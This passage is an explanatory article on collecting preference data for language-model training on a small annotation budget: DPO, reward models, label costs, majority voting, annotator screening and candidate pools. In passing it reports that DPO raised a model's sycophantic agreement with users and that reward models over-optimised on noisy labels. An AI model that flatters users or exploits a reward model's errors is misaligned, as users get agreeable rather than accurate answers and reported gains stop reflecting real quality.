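# Building small preference datasets on a limited annotation budget, and how size trades against quality

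## What preference data is and how a model learns from it

A preference dataset is a collection of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses to it. A judge, either a person or another model, marks one response as better (the chosen response) and the other as worse (the rejected response). Developers use these pairs to train large language models that already write fluently but often answer badly, so that the models behave as people want. Judgements cost money, so most teams have an annotation budget, which caps how many they can buy, and must decide how to spend it.

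*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public collection of people's feedback on chatbots. The prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that its information was from a certain date and that the user should check a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's response. The pair records only that preference, so it doesn't show whether the facts, the length or the caution of the response led to the choice. A model needs many pairs in which these features vary independently to learn which one mattered.

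### Where preference training sits

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good responses to prompts. Preference training usually follows. In many recipes, the last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the model writes answers and a program, such as one that checks final answers in mathematics, rewards the correct ones.

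Imitation and preference training need different data. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The imitation data contain only a polite reply with an apology and a new deadline. The preference data add a second reply, which advises the student to claim to be busy and let the professor deal with it, so the model also learns what to avoid. Comparisons are also easier to get from people than excellent written answers, since most of us can tell which of two emails is better without being able to write an excellent one.

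Preference training does not replace imitation, however. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) found in *Zephyr* that a pretrained model learned nothing useful when trained directly on preference pairs, but the same pairs worked well after supervised fine-tuning.

### From comparisons to scores

A comparison gives an order, while training needs a number to push up or down. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden quality score r, and that the chance of response A beating response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

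p(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose A has a score of 2 and B has a score of 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is 0.73, so a judge should pick A about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

Under this model, even a careful judge can pick B. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a judge perceives each response's true score plus random noise, and picks the response with the larger total. Judges will then often choose the worse of two responses that are nearly equal in quality, which is one reason the quality gap matters to anyone paying for labels.

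The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response changes no probability. Comparisons can therefore show how responses rank and how far apart they are, but not whether any of them is good in absolute terms. The formula also gives each response one score for all judges. If half the judges like long answers and half like short ones, their votes between a long and a short answer split evenly, just as they would for two equally good responses.

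### Training through a reward model

The older way to use the pairs goes through a reward model: a language model whose final layer produces a single score for a response instead of the next token. Developers usually build it from the fine-tuned model and train it to minimise, on average over all pairs,

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

This loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of the label the judge gave. If the reward model scores the chosen response 2 and the rejected one 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, it is 1.31. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that for a fixed set of features this is ordinary logistic regression. The features are a list of numbers that the network produces for each response (4,096 of them in the language model Mistral 7B), and the regression finds weights for the differences between the two lists. In practice, developers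 train the whole network, not just these weights.

The second half of the method is reinforcement learning. The policy (the language model being trained) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty from each score, which grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers. The procedure takes a lot of compute because it involves several large models and the policy has to keep generating text throughout training.

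### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can skip the reward model. Write P(y) for the probability that the policy gives to response y, and P₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gave it. The reinforcement learning stage seeks the highest average reward minus β times the drift from the starting model, and this problem has an exact solution:

P(y) = P₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

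Here β sets the strength of the restraint, and Z is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which nobody can compute. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β · log(P(y)/P₀(y)) + β · log Z

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains is the implicit reward, s(y) = β · log(P(y)/P₀(y)), which is high when the policy makes a response much likelier than the starting model did. Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, puts this quantity where the reward model's score used to be:

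loss = −log sigmoid(s(chosen) − s(rejected))

Training now needs only the pairs and two copies of the language model, one of them frozen. The policy generates no text during training.

For each pair, a training step on this loss raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, scaling both changes by a weight, sigmoid(s(rejected) − s(chosen)). At the start the policy and the frozen copy are identical, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight shrinks for pairs that the policy comes to rank correctly and grows towards 1 for those it ranks the wrong way round. If β is 0.1, a common setting, and the policy now makes the chosen response 20 times as likely as before while the rejected one has not moved, the implicit rewards are 0.3 and 0, and the weight has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.43. (Over a response of 300 tokens,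 a factor of 20 amounts to about one per cent per token.) When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weighting, the model could degenerate. But the weighting also gives mislabelled pairs a large weight, because they look the same as pairs that the policy has yet to learn.

The implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed since training began, so a response can have a higher implicit reward than its rival and still be the less likely of the two. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024), a Mistral 7B model trained with β at 0.1 gave the better response a higher implicit reward in 71.8% of held-out pairs but a higher probability in only 49.5%, up from 43.5% before training. Lowering β to 0.01 raised the latter figure to 60.5%, and the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 compares responses, rose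 from 14.0 to 16.3. At 0.005 the score dropped to 12.4, and a second model broke down entirely. The paper also found that DPO tends to lower token probabilities in general. The loss can still fall when both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls proportionally more.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the ideal DPO policy without assuming that the Bradley-Terry model is true. If chosen and rejected responses come from two independent distributions, this policy is the starting model multiplied by the 1/β power of the ratio of the chosen to the rejected distribution. Training therefore moves probability towards the kinds of response that appear more often as chosen than as rejected. They also prove that an excellent response that appears in no pair gets no push from training. This is too strong for a real network,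 where training on one response shifts others that resemble it, but the pairs still have to include good responses if the policy is to learn to produce them.

### UltraFeedback, the common test bed

Many experiments on preference data start from *UltraFeedback*, a public dataset (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). Its 63,967 prompts come from six existing collections, which range from people's conversations with ChatGPT to questions that test whether models repeat common misconceptions. Four models, drawn at random from a set of 17, answered each prompt. The set ranged from GPT-4 to small open models and included several sizes from the same family, so that a family's writing style would not reveal the quality of a response. The dataset has 255,864 responses, four in each prompt's candidate pool (the set of responses from which one can form a pair).

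For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, following a written standard for each score and giving its reasons. It saw all four responses to a prompt together, to keep the scores consistent. In a separate step, it critiqued each response on its own and gave it an overall score. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on each kind of score, mixed with other public data, and compared the two models on pairs that people had labelled. They did about equally well on three test sets, but on the fourth the model trained on the detailed scores matched the human label 65.2% of the time, against 62.0% for the one trained on overall scores. Cui and colleagues could not tell whether the gain came from scoring the aspects separately or from seeing the responses side by side. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback alone matched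 the human label on 66.8% of pairs on average, where chance is 50%, so GPT-4's scores are a usable but rough substitute for human preference.

DPO needs pairs, so Tunstall and colleagues reduced the four responses to each prompt to one pair, using a method that most later work has copied. They averaged each response's four scores, took the response with the highest mean as chosen, and picked one of the other three at random as rejected. They didn't always reject the worst response because they wanted more variety and a harder task. The resulting dataset has 61,100 pairs for training and 2,000 for testing, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). Training on it took Tunstall and colleagues two to four hours on 16 GPUs. For a new model trained today, every response in the dataset is off-policy, meaning that a different model wrote it, and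 those models date from 2023.

### Does the stage still earn its place?

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of whether preference pairs still add anything, given how much reinforcement learning has grown since 2023. It describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data and code are all public. The researchers ran a reasoning model with seven billion parameters through four combinations of training stages. The average covers ten benchmarks, three of which are also shown separately: AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming) and IFEval (following exact instructions).

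| Stages | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| All three | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

DPO alone did slightly better on average than 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning alone, and adding DPO before reinforcement learning raised the average by 2.2 points. Each result comes from a single run, so a one-point difference could be luck. Scores also moved in different directions across benchmarks. DPO helped most with programming, and reinforcement learning helped most with following instructions.

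A second experiment by Ettinger and colleagues shows that the improvement came from the comparison between chosen and rejected responses. The chosen responses came from Qwen3 32B, a fairly strong model, and the rejected ones from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. Further fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone lowered the score of an earlier version of the model from 70.3 to 64.5, probably because that version had already learned from better examples. Training the same version with DPO on the pairs raised its score to 72.9.

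Preference training can also teach unwanted behavior. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measures how often the 7B Olmo 3 model agrees with a user just to be agreeable. The rate more than doubled after DPO, and reinforcement learning did not reverse the increase.

Leading developers have largely dropped DPO as a separate stage. In *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, an Interconnects conversation from June 2026, Timbers, who worked on Olmo 3, traced the change to DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025. Since then, most leading recipes have moved preferences into the reward used in reinforcement learning. The host, Nathan Lambert, who also worked on Olmo 3, suspected that DPO mainly corrects minor flaws left by fine-tuning on other models' output, and that more polished pipelines have fewer of these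 flaws. He still expected DPO to help teams that are starting to build a recipe. Timbers thought some of the shift was due to fashion rather than careful experiments.

Open recipes from later in 2026 differ on whether to use DPO. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage recipe from Amazon without it. The recipe uses preferences only as the reward in a final round of reinforcement learning, which raised the model's win rate on a creative writing test from 38.6% to 53.0%. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out which texts a model saw in training, keeps the order of fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning.

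### Prompts, pairs and judgements

People use "dataset size" to mean the number of prompts, preference pairs or judgements, and these numbers differ widely in UltraFeedback. It has 63,967 prompts with four responses each. Four responses can be paired in six ways, which would give 383,802 pairs, but Cui and colleagues count 340,025, presumably because tied scores yield no preference. The version that most people train on has one pair per prompt, for a total of 61,100. Each of the 255,864 responses has four scores, which makes just over a million judgements.

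The number of preference pairs a team gets from its annotation budget depends on how it collects judgements. Suppose it can afford 6,000 judgements. If three people vote on every pair, it gets 2,000 pairs with fairly dependable labels. If a judge instead scores single responses, four to a prompt, the same 6,000 judgements cover 1,500 prompts and yield up to 9,000 pairs. But each response appears in three of its prompt's six pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and one bad score can make three labels wrong.

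Preference pairs can be made without a judge comparing the responses. The Olmo 3 preference data include 125,000 pairs in which the larger model's response counts as the better one only because the larger model wrote it.

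## What labels cost, who should give them and how to spread them

Pairs labelled by the size of the models that wrote them, like those in the Olmo 3 data, cost nothing to label. Most other pairs need a judge, and published prices range from under a cent for a model's judgement to 70 cents for a careful human one.

### What teams have paid

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers $0.25 to compare two responses. They aimed for $15 an hour and allowed up to a minute per pair. Median pay was $21 an hour, which implies about 43 seconds per pair. The 10,000 pairs cost $3,000, or $0.30 each, presumably because the platform adds a fee. AlpacaFarm simulates these workers with language models, whose judgments cost $12 per thousand pairs, compared with $300 for people.

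Those are 2023 prices for quick judgements. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a project to train reward models, had people check facts with a search engine and use a model to run code. Each pair took 10 seconds to 5 minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70. Some of the researchers also labelled pairs without pay, and the estimate presumably leaves out their work. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, so 10,000 pairs would take them about a month.

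Machine scoring is cheaper even when the judge is a strong commercial model. The Allen Institute for AI spent about $10,000 using GPT-4o to score responses to 271,000 prompts for its Tülu 3 family of open models, or under four cents a prompt.

Liu and colleagues suggest three unit prices for planning, which they assume rather than measure: 50 cents for a human label, 5 cents for a label from models that see similar human-labelled pairs, and 1 cent for an automatic check that relies mainly on a reward model. Their example splits $50,000 evenly between 50,000 human labels and 500,000 guided model labels, which leaves no money for the several million automatic checks it also counts. At the same prices and with the same split, $3,000 would buy 3,000 human labels and 30,000 guided ones. A team with that budget should probably skip the automatic checks, since Liu and colleagues recommend around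 100,000 human-labelled pairs to train the reward model they rely on.

### One label or three

People often disagree about which response is better, so one option is to have three people judge each pair and take the majority vote. Whether this is worth the money depends on how accurate a single label is. In AlpacaFarm, one person agreed with the majority of three others on 66% of pairs. If everyone is equally accurate and errs independently, a single label is right about 74% of the time.

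Take 75% as a round number. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84

The majority label is better, but it costs three times as much. Comparing it fairly with a single label requires a measure of how much a model can learn from each pair. Suppose people tend to prefer answers with a worked example, and a model must learn this from the labels. If each label is right with probability p, wrong labels cancel some of the right ones, which multiplies the visible preference by 2p − 1 but leaves the random scatter about the same. Scatter in an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, so a preference that looks half as strong takes four times as many pairs to detect. The signal in a pair is therefore roughly (2p − 1)², which is 1 for a perfect label and 0 for a coin flip.

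A single label that is 75% accurate is worth 0.25 of a perfectly labelled pair. A majority vote of three such labels is worth 0.47, or only 0.16 per judgement. Matching 1,000 perfectly labelled pairs therefore takes 4,000 judgements if each goes to a new pair, and about 6,300 if each pair gets three.

This ignores the cost of making the pair. Call that cost m, measured in labels. New pairs give 0.25/(1 + m) per unit of money and triple labels give 0.47/(3 + m), and the two are equal when m is about 1.25. The same sum for other levels of accuracy gives:

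| Accuracy of one label | Accuracy of a majority of three | Signal per judgement, one label | Signal per judgement, three labels | Cost of a pair above which three labels win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.7 labels |
| 75% | 84% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 1.25 labels |
| 90% | 97% | 0.64 | 0.30 | 4.1 labels |

At 25 cents a label, labeling each pair three times is worth the money only if a pair costs more than 31 cents to make. Two short responses from a small model cost far less than that. Triple labeling can be worth it when experts write the prompts by hand, or when the responses are long and a model judges them for a cent a label.

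A team that wants repeated labels can save money by collecting two per pair and asking for a third only when they disagree. This gives the same majority as always collecting three, but takes 2.4 judgements per pair on average and raises the signal per judgement to 0.20. The team should also record whether the vote was split, because split votes are less reliable. At 75% accuracy, two labels that agree are right 90% of the time, but a two-to-one majority is right only 75% of the time, the same as a single label.

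The calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard, that new pairs are as useful as old ones, and that errors are independent and random. The last assumption matters most, because a majority vote repeats any mistake that all the judges share.

Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, tested the same choice on four language tasks. They compared three ways to use a budget of 12,000 judgements. The first labelled 12,000 examples once, and the second labelled 4,000 examples three times. The third labelled 10,000 examples once, trained a model on them, and added two more labels to each of the 1,000 examples with the highest training loss. They simulated each judgement by drawing from the several labels that each example already had in the datasets. The scores below are averages over up to three models.

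| Task | 12,000 labelled once | 4,000 labelled three times | 10,000 once, 1,000 of them relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| Inference between sentences | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
| Question answering | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 |

Single labels beat triple labels in all eleven combinations of task and model, as the formula predicts for cheap examples. The gains from targeted relabelling are less certain because they are smaller than the variation between training runs. But using loss to choose which 1,000 examples to relabel worked better than choosing them at random, so the model's losses did help locate real errors. On the sentiment task, 57% of the labels flagged this way were wrong, and Chen and colleagues found that relabelling 2,000 of the 8,000 examples would have worked better.

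None of these tasks uses preference pairs, and relabelling may help less with those. Most readers would usually agree on a sentence's sentiment, but a preference pair may have a high loss because people are evenly split on it, in which case two more votes will not settle the disagreement.

### What noisy labels do to training

The formula treats wrong labels as if they only made the dataset smaller. An experiment by Dubois and colleagues shows another effect. They randomly flipped 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of the preferences from their simulated judges and trained a reward model on each version. They then used each reward model to pick the best of n responses from a fine-tuned model, raising n to test the limits of this selection.

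With clean labels, the selected responses kept winning more comparisons as n grew. With 25% of labels flipped, the win rate rose at first and then fell, because the search had begun to find responses that the reward model scored highly by mistake. This over-optimisation did not occur with 17.5% of labels flipped and was worse with 35%. It also did not occur when the labels came from thirteen different simulated judges and none were flipped, so the random errors were responsible.

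A noisy dataset can therefore still support light training. Optimising hard against it is risky, so a team that can't afford cleaner labels should stop earlier. The experiment varied the share of flipped labels but not the number of pairs, so it doesn't show whether more pairs would have fixed the problem.

### People or models

Collecting more pairs reduces the effect of random labeling errors, but not of errors the labels share. Dubois and colleagues measured random error by how often one vote differed from the majority of three more votes from the same source, which was 35% of the time for people and 10% for GPT-4 with a fixed prompt. To measure shared error, they compared the majority of four machine votes with the majority of four human votes. The two differed on 33% of pairs for one of the best GPT-4 prompts and on 38% for a pool of thirteen judges built on three models. Some of that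 gap comes from noise in the human votes. Still, GPT-4 usually gives the same label when asked again, so repeat votes add little, and varying the prompt and model didn't bring the labels closer to human ones in this test.

They also trained models with reinforcement learning on each kind of label and had people compare the models' outputs with those of an older OpenAI model. The starting model won 44% of comparisons. Training on human labels raised this to 55%. Training on GPT-4 labels raised it to 50%, about half the gain for a small fraction of the price. A model trained on the noisy simulated labels, a quarter of them flipped, won only 43%, no better than the starting model, although it had appeared to gain ten points in the simulator's own evaluation.

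GPT-4 in 2023 was a much weaker judge than current models. Liu and colleagues made a later comparison using a mix of models from 2024 and 2025. They relabelled pairs that annotators had already verified and counted how often the new labels agreed with the old.

| Who labels | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without model tools | 81% | 76% |
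| Models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

The last row probably looks better than it should, because the examples come from the annotators whose labels serve as the answer key. The gap between people and models is more informative. By the (2p − 1)² rule, a human label carries four times the signal of a machine label on subjective pairs and 1.5 times on objective ones. If human labels cost ten times as much, they would be poor value for both kinds of pair.

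The training results, however, favor human labels. When Liu and colleagues filtered the same pool of new pairs with models alone, the reward model's average score rose by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 for human filtering. The comparison didn't equalize cost, but a gain so close to zero gives little reason to expect much from ten times as many machine labels. The most likely explanation is that the machine errors were not random. Liu and colleagues report strong biases that differed from model to model, especially where a question has several good answers or none.

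The formula can overvalue biased labels, as an extreme case shows. In AlpacaFarm, people preferred the longer response 62% of the time, so a machine that always picked the longer response would be 62% accurate. By the formula, 100,000 of its labels are worth about 5,800 perfect ones, but a model trained on any number of them would learn only to prefer longer responses.

### Extending a small human-labelled seed

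Many methods spend the annotation budget on a seed of human labels and train a model to label the rest. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), the labeller is tiny, with 125 million or 500 million parameters. It learns from the human labels with the ordinary reward model loss, and then scores both responses in every remaining pair. The response with the higher score counts as chosen, and the policy trains on these pairs with DPO. Each pair's loss gets a weight:

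weight = 2 × sigmoid(score of chosen − score of rejected) − 1

A pair with equal scores has a weight of 0, a difference of 1 gives 0.46, and a difference of 3 gives 0.91. The sigmoid of the difference is the labeller's estimate of the probability p that its label is right, so the weight is the factor 2p − 1 from the calculation above.

With human labels for 30% of the data, the method beat DPO on a fully human-labelled dataset in seven of eight comparisons. With a seven-billion-parameter policy, the score rose from 58.5 to 70.8 on helpfulness prompts and from 63.4 to 64.4 on summaries. The method scored lower once, at 69.9 against 71.9, with a smaller policy on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data. In another test, human labels for 20% of the data gave a score of 70.3, against 69.7 for full human labels. Weighting also beat keeping only the most confident 30% or 40% of pairs, partly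 because the best cut-off differed between datasets.

There are reasons to discount these results. The score is the share of prompts on which a separate reward model rates the trained policy above its own fine-tuned starting point. The starting points differed because each policy first imitated the responses its own labeller had chosen, and a policy that starts lower has more room to improve. The score also seems insensitive to label quality. A policy trained on labels from an earlier method scored 81.4, compared with 78.8 for human labels, even though that method's labeller matched human labels only 52.6% of the time, close to chance. Each result comes from a single run. The seed was also large, at 34,000 labels (20% of the main dataset), which would cost $8,500 at AlpacaFarm's rate.

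*Spread Preference Annotation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a much smaller seed and no separate labeller. The policy is first trained with DPO on around 2,000 pairs, 3.3% of the UltraFeedback labels. It then generates two responses to each new prompt, and the one with the higher implicit reward is labelled as chosen. The policy trains on these pairs, with an adjustment for labels that are probably wrong, and the cycle repeats. On AlpacaEval 2, the resulting policy beat one trained on all the UltraFeedback labels. However, GPT-4 produced both the UltraFeedback labels and the AlpacaEval 2 verdicts, so the result shows how far a small seed of GPT-4's preferences can spread. The later rounds also used on-policy responses, which may account for some of the gain.

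Neither method protects against a biased labeller. Confidence weighting can make the problem worse, because a labeller that has learned to favour length will be most confident when one response is much longer than the other. When the policy labels its own responses, each round trains it on the previous round's mistakes.

A team can detect such a bias by keeping a few hundred human labels out of training and splitting them by the suspected feature. Suppose the longer response is better in 62% of the held-out pairs. A labeller that is right on 85% of those pairs and 35% of the others has an overall accuracy of 66%, which looks normal for a small model. The split shows that it does worse than a coin flip when the shorter response is better. The order of the responses needs the same check, because the simulated judges in AlpacaFarm often favoured whichever response came first. Dubois and colleagues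 randomised the order to deal with this.

Liu and colleagues instead use the seed as a source of examples. They test the current reward model on human-labelled pairs and look for unlabelled pairs that resemble its failures. They retrieve up to eight similar pairs for each wrong prediction, and fewer for correct predictions as the model's confidence rises. Several large models then label the new pairs, each with similar human-labelled pairs in its prompt, and the pipeline merges their votes. Adding these examples to the prompts improved the final reward model by 0.9 points. This method suits a small team because they don't have to train a labeller, and the same few thousand human labels can guide any number of machine labels.

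### Which pairs should go to people

If people are better judges but cost more, they should get the pairs on which they add most, which may not be the hardest ones. Liu and colleagues had their annotators start with objective, uncontroversial pairs, because many of the others contained no preference to find. In some, the user had asked a vague question and both responses asked for clarification in slightly different words. When an annotator couldn't decide, the team discarded the pair.

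For mathematics and code, they found models with tools more reliable than annotators, who are rarely experts in every topic. For pairs that need a specialist, the team had to choose between a model that can search and a much more expensive expert. People have the clearest advantage on subjective pairs, where the table above shows a gap of 13 points.

In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a predictor to decide how to split labelling between humans and GPT-4. They collected both kinds of label for about 10,000 pairs and trained reward models on many mixtures of the two. They then fitted the predictor to estimate how good a reward model a given mixture would produce, and searched for the mixture with the best prediction, which also determined the share of human labels. The chosen mixtures produced better reward models than human or GPT-4 labels alone. Human labels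 helped most on prompts with moderate complexity or moderate safety concerns.

That fits Liu and colleagues' experience. On easy pairs a model is usually right, and on the hardest ones people either disagree or lack the knowledge to judge. A small team can't afford thousands of pairs labelled by both people and a model just to fit a predictor. It can instead have two different models label every pair, then send the pairs they disagree on to people, who can discard any without a clear winner. This will miss errors that both models make, so people should also label some randomly chosen pairs.

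### Checking the annotators

The quality of human labels depends heavily on how annotators produce them. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators label three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions, then used each set to improve a reward model that scored 71.0. The score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 when they also had notes on what a good answer to that prompt should contain, and by 3.2 under the full protocol, which included search engines and language models for checking facts. The sets differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, but the full protocol's advantage is much larger than that. A team may therefore do better to pay annotators to spend five careful minutes per pair on fewer pairs than to give quick first impressions of many.

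Screening annotators is cheap by comparison. Dubois and colleagues tested 34 candidates on 25 pairs for which most of the researchers had agreed on the answer, and kept the 16 who matched those answers more than 70% of the time. At $6.50 per candidate, the test cost about $220. During the main work, they also compared each annotator's labels with GPT-4's. One annotator agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, no better than chance, so they removed that person's labels.

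An entry test can't show whether annotators stay careful, so teams mix questions with known answers into the normal work. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these questions need a clear-cut answer and must look like all the others. They suggest using a reward model to pick the pairs on which its predicted preference is furthest from 50%, then having an expert review them. On most of six datasets, the model's preference matched the human label for over 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth.

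They tested the idea with 90 annotators on Prolific. Some test questions were pairs chosen in this way, and others gave an obvious instruction, such as to select the first option. Annotators who answered every realistic question correctly were clearly more accurate on the ordinary pairs than those who missed one. The obvious instructions were worse at separating careful annotators from careless ones, presumably because even careless annotators notice them.

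The recommended number is a few tens to a hundred questions. Suppose a careful annotator gets 95% of them right, so that someone who guesses half the time and is otherwise careful gets 72.5%. With 40 questions and a pass mark of 34, the careful annotator fails about 0.3% of the time and the half-guesser passes about 5% of the time. No pass mark on a ten-question test separates the two as well.

Annotators can also adapt to the test, since a bonus that depends on a pass mark gives them a reason to work just hard enough to clear it. The theory in the golden-questions paper shows that extra questions then help much less than textbook statistics suggests. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare this with a bonus that rises steadily with the score. In their model, the employer's loss from not seeing people's effort falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of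 checks under the steady bonus, but only in inverse proportion to the square root of that number under the pass mark. This result depends on assumptions about how people trade effort against pay and has not been tested in the field, but a proportional bonus is no harder to run.

The same paper reports that, on three of four preference datasets, an expert must recheck 100 to 500 pairs per annotator to tell a fully careful annotator from one who guesses some of the time, even with an ideal test. The number is high because two careful people often disagree. Suppose an annotator and an expert each pick the more popular response in a pair 75% of the time. They will agree on 62.5% of pairs if the annotator is always careful, and on 60% if the annotator guesses on a fifth of them. Detecting a difference of 2.5 percentage points takes many pairs. A company that can pay experts to do that much checking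 could have them do the labelling instead.

Liu and colleagues propose showing annotators some pairs twice and counting how often they repeat their choice. If a careful annotator repeats it 95% of the time, one who guesses on a fifth of pairs will repeat it 86% of the time. This nine-point gap is much easier to detect, and it doesn't depend on whether the annotator shares the expert's taste. However, the method assumes that careless annotators answer at random. Someone who always picks the longer response will be perfectly consistent, so the questions with known answers should include plenty in which the shorter response is right.

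## Generating responses that compete with one another

Even a careful annotator can only choose between the responses they are shown. If both are poor, the policy learns to write one kind of poor response instead of another. If they are almost the same, the label is little better than random. Generating a response usually costs much less than paying a person to judge it, so a team can generate more responses than it will label and have annotators judge only those most worth comparing.

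### Filling the candidate pool

One way to fill a candidate pool is to sample responses from many models. UltraFeedback draws on 17 models, and the more recent ActiveUltraFeedback on 30. The models differ in knowledge, skill and style, so their responses vary a lot, and some are probably better than anything the policy would write. But most or all of the responses are off-policy. Training the policy to avoid a mistake it never makes achieves little, and the policy may struggle to learn from an excellent response in an unfamiliar style.

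Another way is to sample one model several times. A language model picks each token partly at random, so its responses to the same prompt differ. If the model is the policy being trained, the rejected responses contain its own mistakes and the chosen ones are responses it can already produce. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses this method for an agent that carries out long research tasks. The fine-tuned model attempts each task several times, and the two best and two worst attempts form four pairs. About 21,000 pairs remained after those with tied scores were dropped. The method's weakness is a lack of variety, since one model's attempts often share the same error.

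Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) combines the two for LFM2, a family of small models designed to run on phones and laptops. The developers started from about a million conversations, each with one reference response (in instruction data) or two (in preference data). The fine-tuned model wrote five more responses for each conversation. A jury of language models scored all the responses, and the highest-scoring one became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. Ties went to the on-policy response, to keep the data close to what the model writes. For instruction-following prompts, the developers revised the chosen response further with the help of larger models. They then removed weak pairs and overlong conversations, which left about 700,000.

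If all five of the model's attempts fail, a reference response can still win. Liquid AI had also trained the model on the chosen responses from its off-policy preference data in the earlier fine-tuning stage. The jury scored six to seven million responses, or nine to ten for every pair in the final dataset. A team that pays people to judge can mix reference responses with the model's own, but it cannot have every response scored on that scale.

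### What a larger pool buys

Suppose the quality of responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution. The table shows how far the best response is expected to be above the average and above the worst, in standard deviations. It also shows how many comparisons a judge would need if they never made a mistake or contradicted an earlier choice.

| Responses | Best above average | Best to worst | Comparisons to find the best | Comparisons to find best and worst | Comparisons for all pairs |
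|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 7 | 10 | 28 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 15 | 22 | 120 |

Finding the best of eight responses takes seven comparisons because each one eliminates a response. To find the worst as well, the judge starts by comparing the responses in four pairs. The best must be one of the four winners, and the worst must be one of the four losers. Three more comparisons within each group identify both, for a total of ten.

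The label on the final pair is more reliable when the two responses' scores are further apart. If one standard deviation equals one unit of Bradley-Terry score, a judge picks the better response about 75% of the time when the two are 1.1 standard deviations apart, and about 94% of the time when they are 2.8 apart.

The returns shrink as the pool grows, however. Going from two responses to four raises the expected quality of the best one by 0.47 standard deviations, while going from eight to sixteen raises it by 0.34 and takes four times as many extra responses. Larger pools also need more comparisons. With a budget of 6,000 comparisons, annotators can label 6,000 pools of two, but they can find the best and worst responses in only 1,500 pools of four or 600 pools of eight. A team can also train on the intermediate comparisons, although pairs that share responses are not independent.

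A noisy judge reduces the benefit further. Suppose the judge's score for each response is its true quality plus a random error with the same spread as quality. The top-scoring response of eight is then only 1.0 standard deviations above average, which is what a perfect judge gets from a pool of four.

### Ties and errors in a knockout

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, look for the best response with a method they call iterative pairwise ranking. The policy generates five responses to a prompt. A language model compares the first two, then compares the winner with the third, and continues until four comparisons have produced a winner. The method assumes that preferences are transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C) and that the order in which two responses are presented doesn't affect the result.

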